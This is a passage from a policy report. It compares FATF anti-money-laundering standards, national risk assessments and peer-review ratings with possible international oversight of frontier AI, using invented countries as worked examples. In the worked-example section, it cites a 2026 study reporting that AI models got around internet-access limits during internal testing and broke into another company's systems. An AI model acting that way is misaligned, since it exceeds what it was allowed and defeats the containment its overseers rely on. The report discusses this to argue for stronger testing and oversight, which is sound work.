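A standard setter could start with the last column still empty, since the FATF published no list of uncooperative countries until its eleventh year. But the American threat to dollar access predated the FATF, and AI capabilities change too fast to wait eleven years. The leaders at Evian discussed one possible source of leverage, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. If access depended on how well a country supervised its own developers and data centres,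 governments would have a reason to submit to review.

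## Writing the standards and assessing national risk

Only some layers of a FATF standard are compulsory. The FATF (2012) sorts its 40 Recommendations into seven groups, which take up 21 pages. About 90 pages of interpretive notes follow, and countries must meet these too. The examples in the notes and the FATF's separate guidance papers are optional. This structure lets the FATF keep the main text short and make many of its changes in the notes. In 2017, for instance, it revised the notes on weapons-related sanctions and on sharing information about unusual transactions.

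### From a Recommendation to a bank's procedure

Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence, the checks a bank makes to find out who its customers are. Countries must prohibit anonymous accounts and require banks to verify the customer's identity from independent documents, find out who ultimately owns or controls the customer, understand what the account is for, and keep checking that the transactions fit this information. The duty applies when a customer opens an account or makes a one-off payment above $15,000 or €15,000. It also applies whenever the bank suspects laundering or doubts the identity documents it holds. A bank that can't complete the checks must turn the customer away and consider reporting the case.

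The interpretive note adds detail, especially about companies. A bank needs proof that the company exists, along with its address and the names of its senior managers. It must then look for the real owner in a fixed order, starting with anyone who holds a controlling stake, which a country might define as more than 25%. If that leaves doubt, the bank looks for anyone who exercises control by other means. It may record a senior manager instead only if both searches fail.

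The basic duty must be in law, but each country can put the details in a statute or in other enforceable rules. In Tarvia, parliament might pass an act requiring banks to know their customers, and the central bank might then set the ownership threshold at 25%. Each bank would turn these rules into instructions for its staff.

Suppose the drug trafficker's consultancy applies for an account at a Tarvian bank. A clerk asks for its certificate of incorporation and a list of shareholders. The only shareholder is a nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf. The interpretive note lists nominee shareholders as an example of possible higher risk, so the clerk follows the bank's instructions and sends the application to a senior manager, who asks who is behind the nominee and where the money comes from. If the company won't answer, the bank refuses to open the account.

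### The risk-based approach

The bank asked more of this company than it would ask of a schoolteacher opening a savings account. Under this risk-based approach, controls are stricter where the risk is higher and may be lighter where it is lower. According to *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (Ferwerda and Reuter, 2022), the FATF allowed banks to use this approach in 2003 and required it in 2012. Until then, a bank could follow the specified rules without asking whether they suited the customer.

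Recommendation 1 applies the same principle to governments. Each country must "identify, assess, and understand" its risks and make its measures proportionate to them. A government needs to know, for example, whether launderers prefer retail banks or casinos before it can sensibly decide where to send its inspectors.

The FATF limits this discretion. Whatever the assessed risk, countries must prohibit banks from dealing with shell banks, which have no real presence anywhere, and everyone must obey the UN's asset freezes against weapons programmes. Foreign politicians always need a senior manager's approval to open an account. A country can exempt a type of business from some Recommendations only in limited circumstances, generally after assessing its risk as low, and no business may use simplified checks when it suspects laundering.

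In its note to Recommendation 1, the FATF also tells countries that discretion is more appropriate in sectors with greater capacity and experience in controlling laundering. This matters for AI because a sector new to the task should get more detailed rules.

### How a country assesses its risks

Most countries meet Recommendation 1 through a national risk assessment. The FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Guidance* (2025), which draws on the experience of more than 90 countries, recommends a sequence of steps but no set method, and the result doesn't have to be a written document.

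To assess its national risk, a government first needs political backing, an agency to coordinate the work, a clear scope, and data from police, supervisors and businesses. Analysts then study threats (criminals and the money they want to launder), vulnerabilities (weaknesses that criminals can exploit) and consequences (the resulting harm). They combine these into a ranking of risks, and the government adjusts its controls to match, tells businesses what it found and improves the process for next time.

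Tarvia's officials might compare two sectors by scoring each factor from 1 to 3 and multiplying the scores.

| | Banks | Company-formation agents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 (most criminal money passes through an account) | 2 (fewer criminals use them) |
| Vulnerability | 1 (trained staff, yearly inspections) | 3 (nobody checks who owns the companies) |
| Consequences | 2 | 2 |
| Risk score | 6 | 12 |

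Tarvia rates the agents as twice as risky as the banks, although launderers try to move more money through the banks. It therefore moves some inspectors from banks to agents and requires the agents to verify a company's owners before registering it. It also finds that local workers' wage accounts carry little risk, so it lets banks update their records on these customers less often.

The scores are less exact than they look. If the officials had added them instead of multiplying them, the totals would have been 6 and 7, making the two sectors look almost equally risky. If one expert had convinced the officials to lower the agents' threat score from 2 to 1, the sectors would have tied under either method.

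Ferwerda and Reuter propose a measure that is easier to check. They define risk as the number of laundering events in a year multiplied by the average sum laundered, assuming that harm grows with the amount. If criminals run 40 schemes a year through Tarvia's banks at an average of €200,000, the banks' risk is €8 million. If they run 30 schemes through its companies at an average of €1 million, the agents' risk is €30 million. Both estimates would be rough, but evidence could prove them wrong. If police uncovered a €20 million scheme in a bank, Tarvia would know that its figure for banks was too low.

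Neither method deals with displacement. Once Tarvia tightens its checks on company agents, launderers may start buying property instead, so acting on the ranking can make it outdated. Ferwerda and Reuter compare displacement to a town raising its flood defences and sending the water to its neighbours.

### What reviewers found in published assessments

Ferwerda and Reuter examined 11 national risk assessments that eight countries published before 2020: Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose countries with sophisticated financial regulators, which should have been among the best at assessing money laundering risk. A peer-reviewed version of the study, *National assessments of money laundering risks* (2024), concludes that none "showed more than minimal competence at risk assessment".

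Many of the ratings had little to do with the evidence. The assessments discussed at length the crimes that produce dirty money, but only Switzerland used this analysis to rate sectors, and no country used it to support its recommendations. The United States had a set of 5,000 closed cases, which Ferwerda and Reuter call unprecedented in this field, but it published no table of what they contained and used them only for anecdotes.

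The data were thin, and governments often misread them. Countries relied mainly on expert opinion, yet only the Netherlands reported how many experts it had consulted. When experts disagreed, the Dutch averaged their answers, the Italians made them reach a consensus, and Canadian officials picked the view they found most convincing. Reports of suspicious transactions offer firmer numbers, but analysts rarely compared them with the total number of transactions. Ferwerda and Reuter give the example of a country that is the source of 50% of suspicious transactions but 75% of all transactions. Its share of suspicious transactions makes it look dangerous, even though its transactions are less likely than average to be suspicious.

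No country defined "high risk". Canada gave that label to 16 of 27 sectors and products and the United Kingdom gave it to 3 of 12, but this doesn't mean that Canada is more exposed. Canada rated the risk before taking its controls into account, and the two countries may have meant different things by "high risk".

Ferwerda and Reuter found that most countries repeated the FATF's definitions in their national risk assessments without explaining how they would measure a threat or a vulnerability. They suspect that some governments treat the assessments as box-checking. During peer review, the FATF's assessors examine a country's understanding of its risks, and Canada, Italy, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States each published an assessment in the year of the assessors' visit or the year before. The World Bank, which has helped more than 100 countries with their assessments,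 supplies a spreadsheet-based tool. In its workshops, it also asks officials to advise an imaginary criminal on the best way to launder money in their country. According to Ferwerda and Reuter, this exercise has often produced more realistic conclusions than the spreadsheets.

These findings cover rich countries and mostly first attempts, so later assessments may be better. Ferwerda and Reuter also think the process has value even when the document is weak, because it brings agencies together to share what they know. But countries can't easily learn from an earlier assessment if nobody explained how it was done. The team behind Canada's second assessment, when Ferwerda and Reuter questioned them, didn't know exactly how their predecessors had done the first.

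The problems extend beyond the eight countries. The Basel Institute on Governance's *National money laundering and terrorist financing risk assessments* lists common failings, including missing data, the absence of lawyers and estate agents from the process, and a lack of simplified procedures for low risks.

### Why banks are too cautious

Simplified procedures are lacking partly because of banks' incentives. The fine for missing a launderer, occasionally hundreds of millions of dollars, far outweighs the business a bank loses by refusing an honest shopkeeper or a small charity, as it does with accounts for banks in small countries. Ferwerda and Reuter point out that laundering itself does a bank no harm and may even be profitable. The bank's risk is that the authorities will catch it. A sensible compliance officer will therefore add checks that protect the bank, whether or not they stop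 any crime.

The FATF tried to correct this in February 2025. Under the 2012 wording, countries that found lower risks "may decide to allow simplified measures" under certain conditions. Countries must now "allow and encourage" such measures. The FATF (2025) linked the change to the roughly 1.4 billion people who have no bank account. Supervisors must also look at the safeguards a bank already has, so that they don't push it into needless checks. The FATF no longer treats remote account opening as a sign of higher risk if suitable safeguards are in place.

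The new wording gives banks a stronger justification for simplifying checks on low-risk customers. It probably won't be enough by itself, because a bank that simplifies its checks and misjudges a customer can still expect more trouble than one that turned the customer away. That would change only if supervisors criticised excessive checks about as readily as they punish weak ones.

### How the EU AI Act grades risk

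The EU's AI Act also matches duties to risk, but its legislators did most of the grading themselves. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Providers of some systems, including chatbots, must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and most other uses carry few duties or none. Under the FATF's approach, Tarvia can raise or lower a sector's risk rating after a new national assessment, whereas an EU country can't decide by itself that recruitment software is low risk. This stops a government from favouring a local company with a generous rating, but it also means that any mistake the legislators made in grading a use applies across the whole EU.

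The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this threshold as in force, but the United States has revoked the order that contained its own threshold.

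Like the $15,000 limit for one-off payments, the compute threshold is easy to apply but encourages people to stay just below it. The FATF deals with this by counting linked payments together. Ansari reports four ways of staying under a compute threshold, which the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more compute when the model answers questions. A regulator could deal with some of this by counting linked training runs together, but the last method needs no extra training. In Ansari's example, a model that makes many attempts at each answer might reach an ability with 10^24 training operations that would normally take 10^26. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine first but aren't enough on their own.

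Above the threshold, the Act relies on developers to assess their own models, much as the FATF relies on banks to assess their customers. Ansari cites Carey's objection that this lets private companies define the risk. Developers also have different incentives from banks. A bank tends to be cautious because a small customer is worth little to it, whereas a new frontier model may be worth billions to its developer, and a high risk rating could delay its release. An AI regulator should expect ratings that are too low and would need a way to check them.

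### Grading a model with no track record

The main objection to using the risk-based approach for frontier AI is that a new model has no history and its developer may not know everything it can do, whereas banks have dealt with cash businesses, foreign politicians and nominee shareholders for decades. The difference is smaller than it seems. The eight countries had long experience of laundering and still assessed it badly, in part because successful launderers stay hidden. A developer also has an advantage over a bank, since it can test a model thousands of times before release and a bank has no equivalent way to test a customer.

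But tests reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out. Users may later connect the model to other software, give it a lasting memory or let it work on a problem for longer. As Ansari notes, the resulting ability can come as much from the surrounding software as from the model. A model that passed its tests in March may therefore be able to do something dangerous in June, even though its developer hasn't changed it.

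Rare disasters also make AI risk hard to assess. Ferwerda and Reuter can measure laundering by its frequency because it happens all the time, and the FATF lets countries leave out consequences because they are hard to measure. An AI assessment couldn't rely on frequency, since it would have to cover events that have never happened. It would also have to include consequences, which would matter more than any other factor, because one person who used a model to make a pathogen could do more harm than a million students who used it to cheat.

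Tarvia could still carry out a national AI risk assessment. The threats would include criminals who misuse models and models that act against their users' instructions. The vulnerabilities might include hospitals that depend on one foreign model and have no backup. Tarvia has no frontier developer, so most of the steps it could take would concern how its own institutions use AI. It would need information from companies abroad to assess the other risks.

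It would also lack comparable figures. In *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report that participants at an April 2026 expert meeting asked for common definitions of AI incidents, including a way to tell near misses from failures. Without these, Tarvia's count of incidents would be hard to compare with its neighbour's.

The pace would also have to be faster. British law requires the government to assess money-laundering risk, and the *National Risk Assessment of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing 2025* (2025) was only its fourth such report in ten years. On that schedule, an AI assessment would be out of date long before the next one appeared. One official at the April meeting described refreshing AI policy roughly every six months, which is closer to the right pace.

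Under the note to the FATF's Recommendation 1, a sector's discretion depends partly on its capacity and experience. Frontier developers have plenty of technical capacity but little experience of controlling these risks, so by that test they should get less discretion than banks. Recommendation 15 requires banks to assess the laundering risk of a new product before launching it, and the equivalent for AI would be an assessment before release. A model would then qualify for lighter treatment only once there was evidence that its risk was low. Developers of harmless models would face some needless delay, and regulators would have to relax the rules as evidence came in. The FATF did not clearly encourage such relaxation until 2025.

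### Which AI practices are ready for a standard

Governments can agree on what AI developers must do before agreeing on how well they must do it. The EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima code both expect developers of advanced models to assess risks, secure their models and report or share information about incidents. These duties look ready for an international standard, but most measures of how well developers fulfil them do not.

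| Practice | Ready to be a duty? | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release and keeping the results | Yes | Which tests to use and what result is acceptable |
| Protecting model files against theft | Yes | How much protection a given model needs |
| Reporting serious incidents | Yes | What counts as an incident or a near miss |
| Notifying the government of very large training runs | Yes, as a first filter | Where to set the threshold and how to count compute used after training |
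| Passing a test that shows a model is safe | No | Whether any test could show this |
| Lighter duties for frontier models rated low risk | Not yet | What evidence would justify the rating |

Developers could easily satisfy a duty to test with weak tests, just as some governments satisfied Recommendation 1 with weak assessments. A standard could guard against this by requiring developers to give regulators their methods as well as their results, and by letting outsiders run their own tests. In finance, for example, researchers in a 2011 World Bank study that Ferwerda and Reuter describe posed as customers and emailed firms that set up companies. Firms in the United States and the United Kingdom were much more willing to break the rules than those in the British Virgin Islands and the Bahamas, which had worse reputations.

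The FATF's layered format would suit AI, where the duties are clearer than the measurements. The main text of an AI standard could require testing, security and incident reports, while the notes set the compute threshold and current test methods, which members could revise every few months. The notes could also hold a list of actions that AI agents must never take. One participant at the April meeting proposed such a list and wanted it to be easy to change as the technology develops.

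## Rating countries by peer review

The FATF sends officials from other governments to examine whether a country meets its standards. Each evaluation takes well over a year and ends in 51 ratings. Forty of these, one for each Recommendation, cover the country's laws and institutions, and the other 11 cover results.

### How an evaluation runs

The FATF began its current round of evaluations in 2024 and plans to complete it in six years. It sets the order by how long ago a country was last evaluated, how high its risks are, and how large its economy and financial sector are (FATF 2022). Under the FATF's Procedures for the round, the country and the secretariat agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary debates the report.

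The FATF's president confirms a team of five or six assessors at least seven months before the visit. Most are officials from member governments, and the team must include specialists in law, finance and law enforcement. All must first pass a training course, but the FATF asks for only one to have done an evaluation before, and only "to the extent possible".

Finding assessors is a burden on members. In an early version of the Procedures, published before the round began, the FATF (2022) expected the largest countries to supply assessors at least nine times and called a minimum of five "a huge effort for smaller countries". It has since adopted a formula for each member's share, and it will charge members that have not met theirs by June 2031.

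Seven months before the visit, the country sends a written submission describing its risks and any laws that have changed since its last evaluation. The assessors concentrate on the Recommendations where the country's rules or the FATF's standard has changed, and most other ratings carry over. The FATF also asks other governments how well the country has answered their requests for help, because a country is unlikely to report that it ignores such requests.

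The assessors then decide which areas to examine most closely. In Tarvia they would probably pick company-formation agents, because the country scored them as twice as risky as banks in its own risk assessment. The assessors put their choices in a scoping note and send a draft to the country six months before the visit. They try to reach agreement with the country on the note but make the final decision themselves, and they can't leave out a low-risk sector entirely. About four months before the visit, the country sends statistics, case studies and other evidence that its system works.

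The visit lasts 13 to 16 working days. The assessors spend nine or ten of them meeting police, prosecutors, supervisors, banks and other businesses, and can ask officials to leave the room if a banker might not speak freely in front of them. The host country has to guard against listening devices in both the meetings and the team's own discussions. In the last two or three days the assessors agree on preliminary ratings, and before they leave they give the country a written summary of their main findings.

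At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary, and much of that time is for comments. The country has four weeks to respond to a first draft and comments again on a second. Three reviewers, from countries other than the assessors' own, check whether the second draft applies the standards correctly and supports its conclusions. They can't change the draft, but the assessors have to answer their substantive points. The assessors and the country then meet to resolve as many disagreements as they can.

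Every delegation receives the draft six weeks before the plenary. A working group picks the main points of dispute, usually five and at most seven. The plenary spends three to four hours on them and can change the draft only by consensus.

After the plenary adopts a report, governments and other bodies in the network have two weeks to point out serious errors. The FATF considers an error further only if at least two of them raise it. Under the Procedures, the FATF ordinarily publishes the report within six weeks, but recent reports have taken longer. It adopted its reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 and planned to publish them in September or October.

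### Two scales

Technical compliance ratings measure how well a country's laws and institutions meet each of the 40 Recommendations. Effectiveness ratings measure whether the system produces results, judged on the 11 immediate outcomes. Each scale has four levels, which the FATF (2022) defines as follows.

| Technical compliance | Shortcomings | Effectiveness | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
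| Compliant | None | High | Minor |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Fundamental |

The FATF treats the top two levels on each scale as satisfactory. The effectiveness scale is worded more leniently, because a country that needs moderate improvements still passes, while moderate shortcomings in a law result in a fail.

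Tarvia's law on company ownership might earn a "largely compliant" rating. But because nobody enforces it, Tarvia would probably get a low rating on the matching outcome, which requires the authorities to have reliable information about owners.

Before 2013, the FATF gave each Recommendation a single rating, so a country with well-drafted laws could rate well even if it enforced them poorly. Separate ratings for effectiveness made poor enforcement visible. Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter argued in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) that evaluators under the older system concentrated on whether countries complied with the standards and gathered little evidence of what compliance achieved.

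### Three years to fix the main problems

The FATF revised its assessment method again in 2022. *AMLi Guest Writer on the potential impact of FATF’s revised methodology* (Dalip, 2022) highlights its greater emphasis on effectiveness and on each country's own risks, and its more specific recommendations with deadlines. The FATF also began to judge financial institutions separately from other businesses, such as lawyers and estate agents. Previously, one rating covered the preventive checks of both, so strong checks by banks could offset weak checks by lawyers.

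The deadlines come in a roadmap of "key recommended actions", which the plenary adopts with the report. The roadmap normally contains at most two or three actions for each outcome on which the country did badly. The FATF's president sends it to the responsible minister, and the country has three years to complete all or nearly all of the actions.

What happens during those years depends on the ratings. Countries that did well go into regular follow-up. The FATF puts a country into enhanced follow-up if it has any of these results:

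- one non-compliant rating, or five partially compliant ones
- a partially compliant rating on any of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions
- a low rating on one outcome, or moderate ratings on six

The very worst results can start the process that leads to the grey list.

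In enhanced follow-up, experts from other countries check a country's progress on every action in its roadmap. If the country has not done enough after three years, the FATF sends a mission to meet its ministers within six months. The FATF can then declare publicly that the country falls short and consider suspending the country if it is a member.

Regular follow-up is much lighter. The country reports on its own progress towards better results, and no expert checks the report. The plenary discusses it only if the country admits that some actions are unfinished, which gives a government a reason to overstate its progress. For its best performers, the FATF has returned to the self-assessment it stopped relying on in 1991, presumably to save experts' time for the countries that need them most.

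A country that has changed its laws can ask the FATF to raise its technical compliance ratings during follow-up. For example, according to the FATF's *The United Kingdom's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2022), the UK moved from partially compliant to compliant on correspondent banking, which left it compliant or largely compliant on 39 of the 40 Recommendations. Effectiveness ratings do not change until the next full evaluation.

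### Singapore's report

The FATF (2025) adopted its first two reports of the new round in October 2025 and adopted Singapore's four months later. Assessors from the FATF and the Asia/Pacific Group had visited Singapore in July 2025, and the report came out on 6 May 2026 (FATF, *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing*, 2026).

Singapore did well. It received a substantial rating on seven of the 11 outcomes and moved from enhanced follow-up, where it was placed after its 2016 evaluation, to regular follow-up, according to the news site Mothership (2026). Under the follow-up rules, this means Singapore had no non-compliant ratings and at most four partially compliant ones among the 40 ratings of its laws.

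Even so, Singapore got only a moderate rating for preventing the misuse of companies and trusts, which means it needs major improvements there. In its announcement of the result, *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, Singapore's Ministry of Finance stressed that the country had improved its result although the standards had become stricter. In its own announcement, the FATF praised a competent and coordinated system but credited it with only "some successes" against financial crime.

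The FATF's ratings table allows a comparison with six other countries on the first six outcomes. The remaining five cover investigations and prosecutions, confiscation, and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes.

| | 1. Understanding of risk | 2. International cooperation | 3. Financial firms | 4. Other businesses | 5. Companies and trusts | 6. Financial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
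| Austria | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Belgium | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Italy | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Latvia | High | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | High | High |
| Malaysia | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
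| Serbia | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate |
| Singapore | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial |

Singapore is the only one of the seven countries to receive a passing rating for businesses outside finance. Rating these businesses separately from banks has therefore exposed a weakness that a joint rating would have obscured.

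Companies and trusts show why a country can have strong laws but weak results. A parliament can create a register of owners with one act, but somebody then has to check the entries and punish false ones. The FATF examined a sample of 59 evaluations from the previous round and found that all FATF members and 93% of other countries had registers with basic information on companies. Most countries in the sample also had other sources of information about owners, such as banks' customer records, but 84% of these countries still had a low or moderate rating. Many seldom applied the penalties in their laws. About two-thirds of countries allowed nominees, the stand-in shareholders that the drug trafficker's consultancy used, but only about a third had suitable safeguards.

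### The worldwide gap between laws and results

The FATF's 2022 report combined the ratings of 120 countries from the previous round. On average, countries received passing ratings on 76% of the Recommendations but on only 21% of the outcomes. FATF members averaged 85% and 43%, while countries that belong only to a regional body averaged 73% and 14%.

Under the 2013 method, the share of countries that passed varied widely between outcomes. Outcome 3 covered all supervisors, and outcome 4 covered the checks made by all businesses, including banks.

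| Outcome | FATF members that passed | Other countries that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding of risk | 83% | 19% |
| 2. International cooperation | 86% | 42% |
| 3. Supervision | 17% | 7% |
| 4. Preventive checks by businesses | 0% | 3% |
| 5. Companies and trusts | 16% | 7% |

FATF members passed easily on work that officials can do among themselves, such as studying risks and answering foreign requests, but did badly wherever the result depended on thousands of private firms. None passed on how well businesses carried out customer checks, although nearly all had good laws on those checks (97%) and on supervisors' powers (90%).

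Banks did much better than other businesses. In 72% of the countries in the sample of 59 evaluations, banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the country's risks. Estate agents did so in 10%, and firms that set up companies and trusts in 6%. Supervisors tended to understand the risks in banking far better than those in other sectors. In 59% of countries, supervisors' penalties had little or no effect.

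A commentator in AML Intelligence called the FATF's report the most honest account so far, but described its headline claim that compliance rose from 36% to 76% as "creative spin", because no country gets a single overall rating. The objection is fair, since the 76% is an average over 40 separate ratings and doesn't mean that three-quarters of countries meet the whole standard. The two rounds also covered different groups of countries, and the earlier one used an older version of the Recommendations.

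Part of the gap between 76% and 21% reflects the years that countries had to improve their laws after the assessors left. The FATF updated the figures for laws with later re-ratings but took effectiveness from the original evaluations. The re-ratings made a large difference in some areas, such as Recommendation 1, which covers risk assessment, where they raised the share of countries that passed from 51% to 75%. But the gap is too wide for the extra time to explain all of it, particularly for supervision and preventive checks.

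### Different teams, different judgements

A rating depends on whether a small team of assessors considers a problem moderate or major, and each country gets a different team. To keep ratings consistent, the FATF trains assessors, gives them a common method, uses three reviewers and allows objections before publication. It also accepts that earlier teams have made mistakes. Assessors may now depart from an old rating even if neither the law nor the standard has changed, as long as they explain why. The FATF says that this protects its "brand".

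The seven sets of ratings from the current round show how hard it is for an outsider to check whether assessors apply the same standard. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, evaluated Latvia and Serbia, which passed on nine of their 12 ratings for the first six outcomes. The five countries assessed through the FATF passed on 15 of 30, although they include much larger financial centres. MONEYVAL's assessors may have been more lenient, or Latvia and Serbia may have worked harder. Two countries are too few to tell. A proper test would have two teams rate the same country independently.

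Ferwerda and Reuter had a low opinion of the national risk assessments they studied from eight FATF members, yet the FATF gave more than 80% of its members a pass for understanding their risks. The comparison is a rough check on those ratings, because the FATF also considers what officials know and how they coordinate, which may be better than the documents they publish. But an assessor who gave much weight to the quality of the analysis would have struggled to award so many passes.

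### Bargaining over ratings

Every delegation in the plenary represents a government that will also be evaluated, so members have reason to be lenient with one another. The consensus rule gives the assessors some protection, because one firm objector can stop a country from getting a better rating. The same rule makes it hard to lower a rating that is too generous.

A country has many chances to argue its case before then. It sees two drafts of the section on its laws, two outlines of the findings on effectiveness and two drafts of the full report, and then meets the assessors in person. Some of this is necessary, because officials from abroad will misunderstand things that the country can correct. The FATF requires the assessors to explain how they used the country's information and to say clearly when they will not change their minds.

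Austria's evaluation, led by the International Monetary Fund, suggests how much ratings can change between draft and publication. An early draft reportedly rated the country low on two outcomes, after the assessors found that businesses outside finance generally didn't vet clients or report suspicions. The published rating for those businesses is moderate. The difference matters because a single low rating is enough to put a country in enhanced follow-up. Austria may have produced better evidence or argued well, but outsiders can't tell which because drafts and comments are confidential.

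### Reforms on the eve of a visit

Assessors base their ratings only on laws that are in force by the end of the visit. This stops governments from earning credit for promised laws, but it also encourages them to rush. In the FATF's sample, nearly two-thirds of countries had finished their risk assessments in the year before the assessors arrived, and about a third of those had done so in the last six months. For more than half of all countries in the sample, it was their first risk assessment.

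The FATF presents this as evidence that evaluations push governments to act, which is plausible. It also acknowledges that countries had no time to act on the risks they had found. The effectiveness scale is a partial remedy, because a law that took effect last month has produced no cases for assessors to examine. Governments could also let standards slip after the assessors leave. If a country weakens an important law or its results get much worse, the plenary can demand a new report, but only once someone has noticed the change.

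### Activity counted as results

To rate a country on the 11 outcomes, assessors look at activity such as inspections, reports, prosecutions and requests for evidence. These are signs of effort, and a country can produce more of them without making it much harder for criminals to launder money. None of the outcomes is the amount of money laundered, which nobody can measure well.

International cooperation, on which FATF members scored best, is the clearest case. The FATF found that most countries in its sample cooperated effectively with foreign authorities, but that this cooperation was "not having an impact" on successful investigations or on the recovery of criminal assets. It suggested, among other things, that countries exchange information more often. If a country can pass on an outcome without achieving that outcome's main purpose, the rating describes activity more than results, and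 the complaint that Halliday, Levi and Reuter made about the older evaluations still partly applies.

The FATF can reasonably reply that it judges the 11 outcomes together. A country that exchanges plenty of information but convicts nobody will get a poor rating for its prosecutions. The FATF also tells assessors to weigh the evidence against the country's main risks, so a long list of minor cases should count for little in a country with large-scale laundering. The full set of ratings is therefore more informative than any single rating, and much more informative than a headline average.

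## Rating governments on frontier AI safety

No organisation yet sends officials to a country to rate how well it supervises frontier AI developers. A peer review of this kind could rate laws and results separately, as the FATF does. Assessors could read most of the laws from abroad, but much of the evidence about results would be in the files of developers and their regulators.

### A worked example

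All facts and figures in this example are invented. Tarvia has no frontier developer, so this example uses a second imaginary country, Norvane, which has a frontier developer and several large data centres. Norvane passed an AI safety act two years ago and set up a regulator. Assessors from other governments now rate Norvane on the FATF's two four-level scales. They first check four legal requirements by reading the act and its regulations.

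| Legal requirement | What the assessors find | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | The act requires tests before release but exempts models that the developer uses only in-house | Partially compliant |
| Report serious incidents and near misses | Developers must report within 72 hours, but the regulator has no arrangement for sharing the lessons | Largely compliant |
| Submit to inspection | The regulator can enter offices, question staff and run its own tests | Compliant |
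| Protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft | Norvane has only voluntary guidance | Non-compliant |

The exemption for in-house models matters because a model can do harm before release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe how OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A law like Norvane's would not have required OpenAI to test those models for dangerous abilities first.

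The assessors then rate three results.

| Result | Source of evidence | What the assessors find | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer finds dangerous abilities before release | Dated test reports, compared with later discoveries | Tests found three of the five dangerous abilities now known in its models, and outsiders found the other two after release | Moderate |
| The developer reports incidents and the regulator acts on them | The company's logs, compared with the regulator's files | The logs contain 14 reportable incidents. The developer reported two, and the regulator followed up one and published the outcome | Low |
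| Model weights stay secure | A staged break-in by hired security testers | The testers took over a staff account but could not copy the weights | Substantial |

The regulator's files alone would have shown only two incidents in two years. Comparing them with the company's logs reveals 12 more that went unreported. Foreign officials could choose several months at random and have an independent auditor count the logged incidents at the company's premises, so they wouldn't have to read the logs themselves.

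A result of three out of five may make the testing look better than it is, because the total leaves out dangerous abilities that nobody has found yet. The assessors would therefore also examine how the developer ran its tests, such as whether it gave the model the tools that customers would later connect to it.

Norvane's model weights are well secured even though no law requires it, unlike company ownership in Tarvia, where there is a law but the results are poor. That security depends on one company's choices, which new managers could reverse, so the assessors would still recommend a legal duty.

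### Ratings based on public documents

The closest existing attempt to rate governments on frontier AI is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it, and contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. The team assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks at the end of August 2026, including the United States, China, Egypt and Ethiopia.

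The team answered yes or no to 130 detailed indicators, such as whether a country's law requires developers to report AI incidents. For each of 22 broader indicators, it used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D. A higher tier requires a particular combination of arrangements, and often a record of official action since January 2024. Like the FATF, the team gave no country an overall score. It takes tiers S and A to indicate "relatively stable arrangements".

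| Dimension | Ratings in tier S or A | Least common arrangement (countries in tier S or A) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting anomalies (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders (7) |
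| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on how developers deploy models (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Governments did best on work that officials can largely do themselves. Sixteen of the 24 reached one of the top two tiers for setting standards, and 16 did so for monitoring signs of risk. Governments did much worse where they needed companies to report incidents or restrict a model. The FATF's ratings show the same pattern.

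Under the World Internet Conference's criteria, a country reaches tier A for incident reporting if it has an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of a specific incident. Norvane has all three, so it would join the six countries with "relatively stable arrangements" even though its developer hid most of its incidents. The team worked only from public documents, so it could not have detected this. It also answered "no" wherever it found no evidence, which penalises governments that publish little.

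Some of the criteria give a government credit for what its companies do. A country can reach tier A for safety testing without a law that requires testing, if domestic institutions, which may be the developers themselves, have published adversarial tests of particular models and evaluations of whole systems. None of the 130 indicators deals specifically with protecting model weights from theft. The framework would still make a good first draft of the legal half of a peer review, because it sets out in advance what evidence each rating requires.

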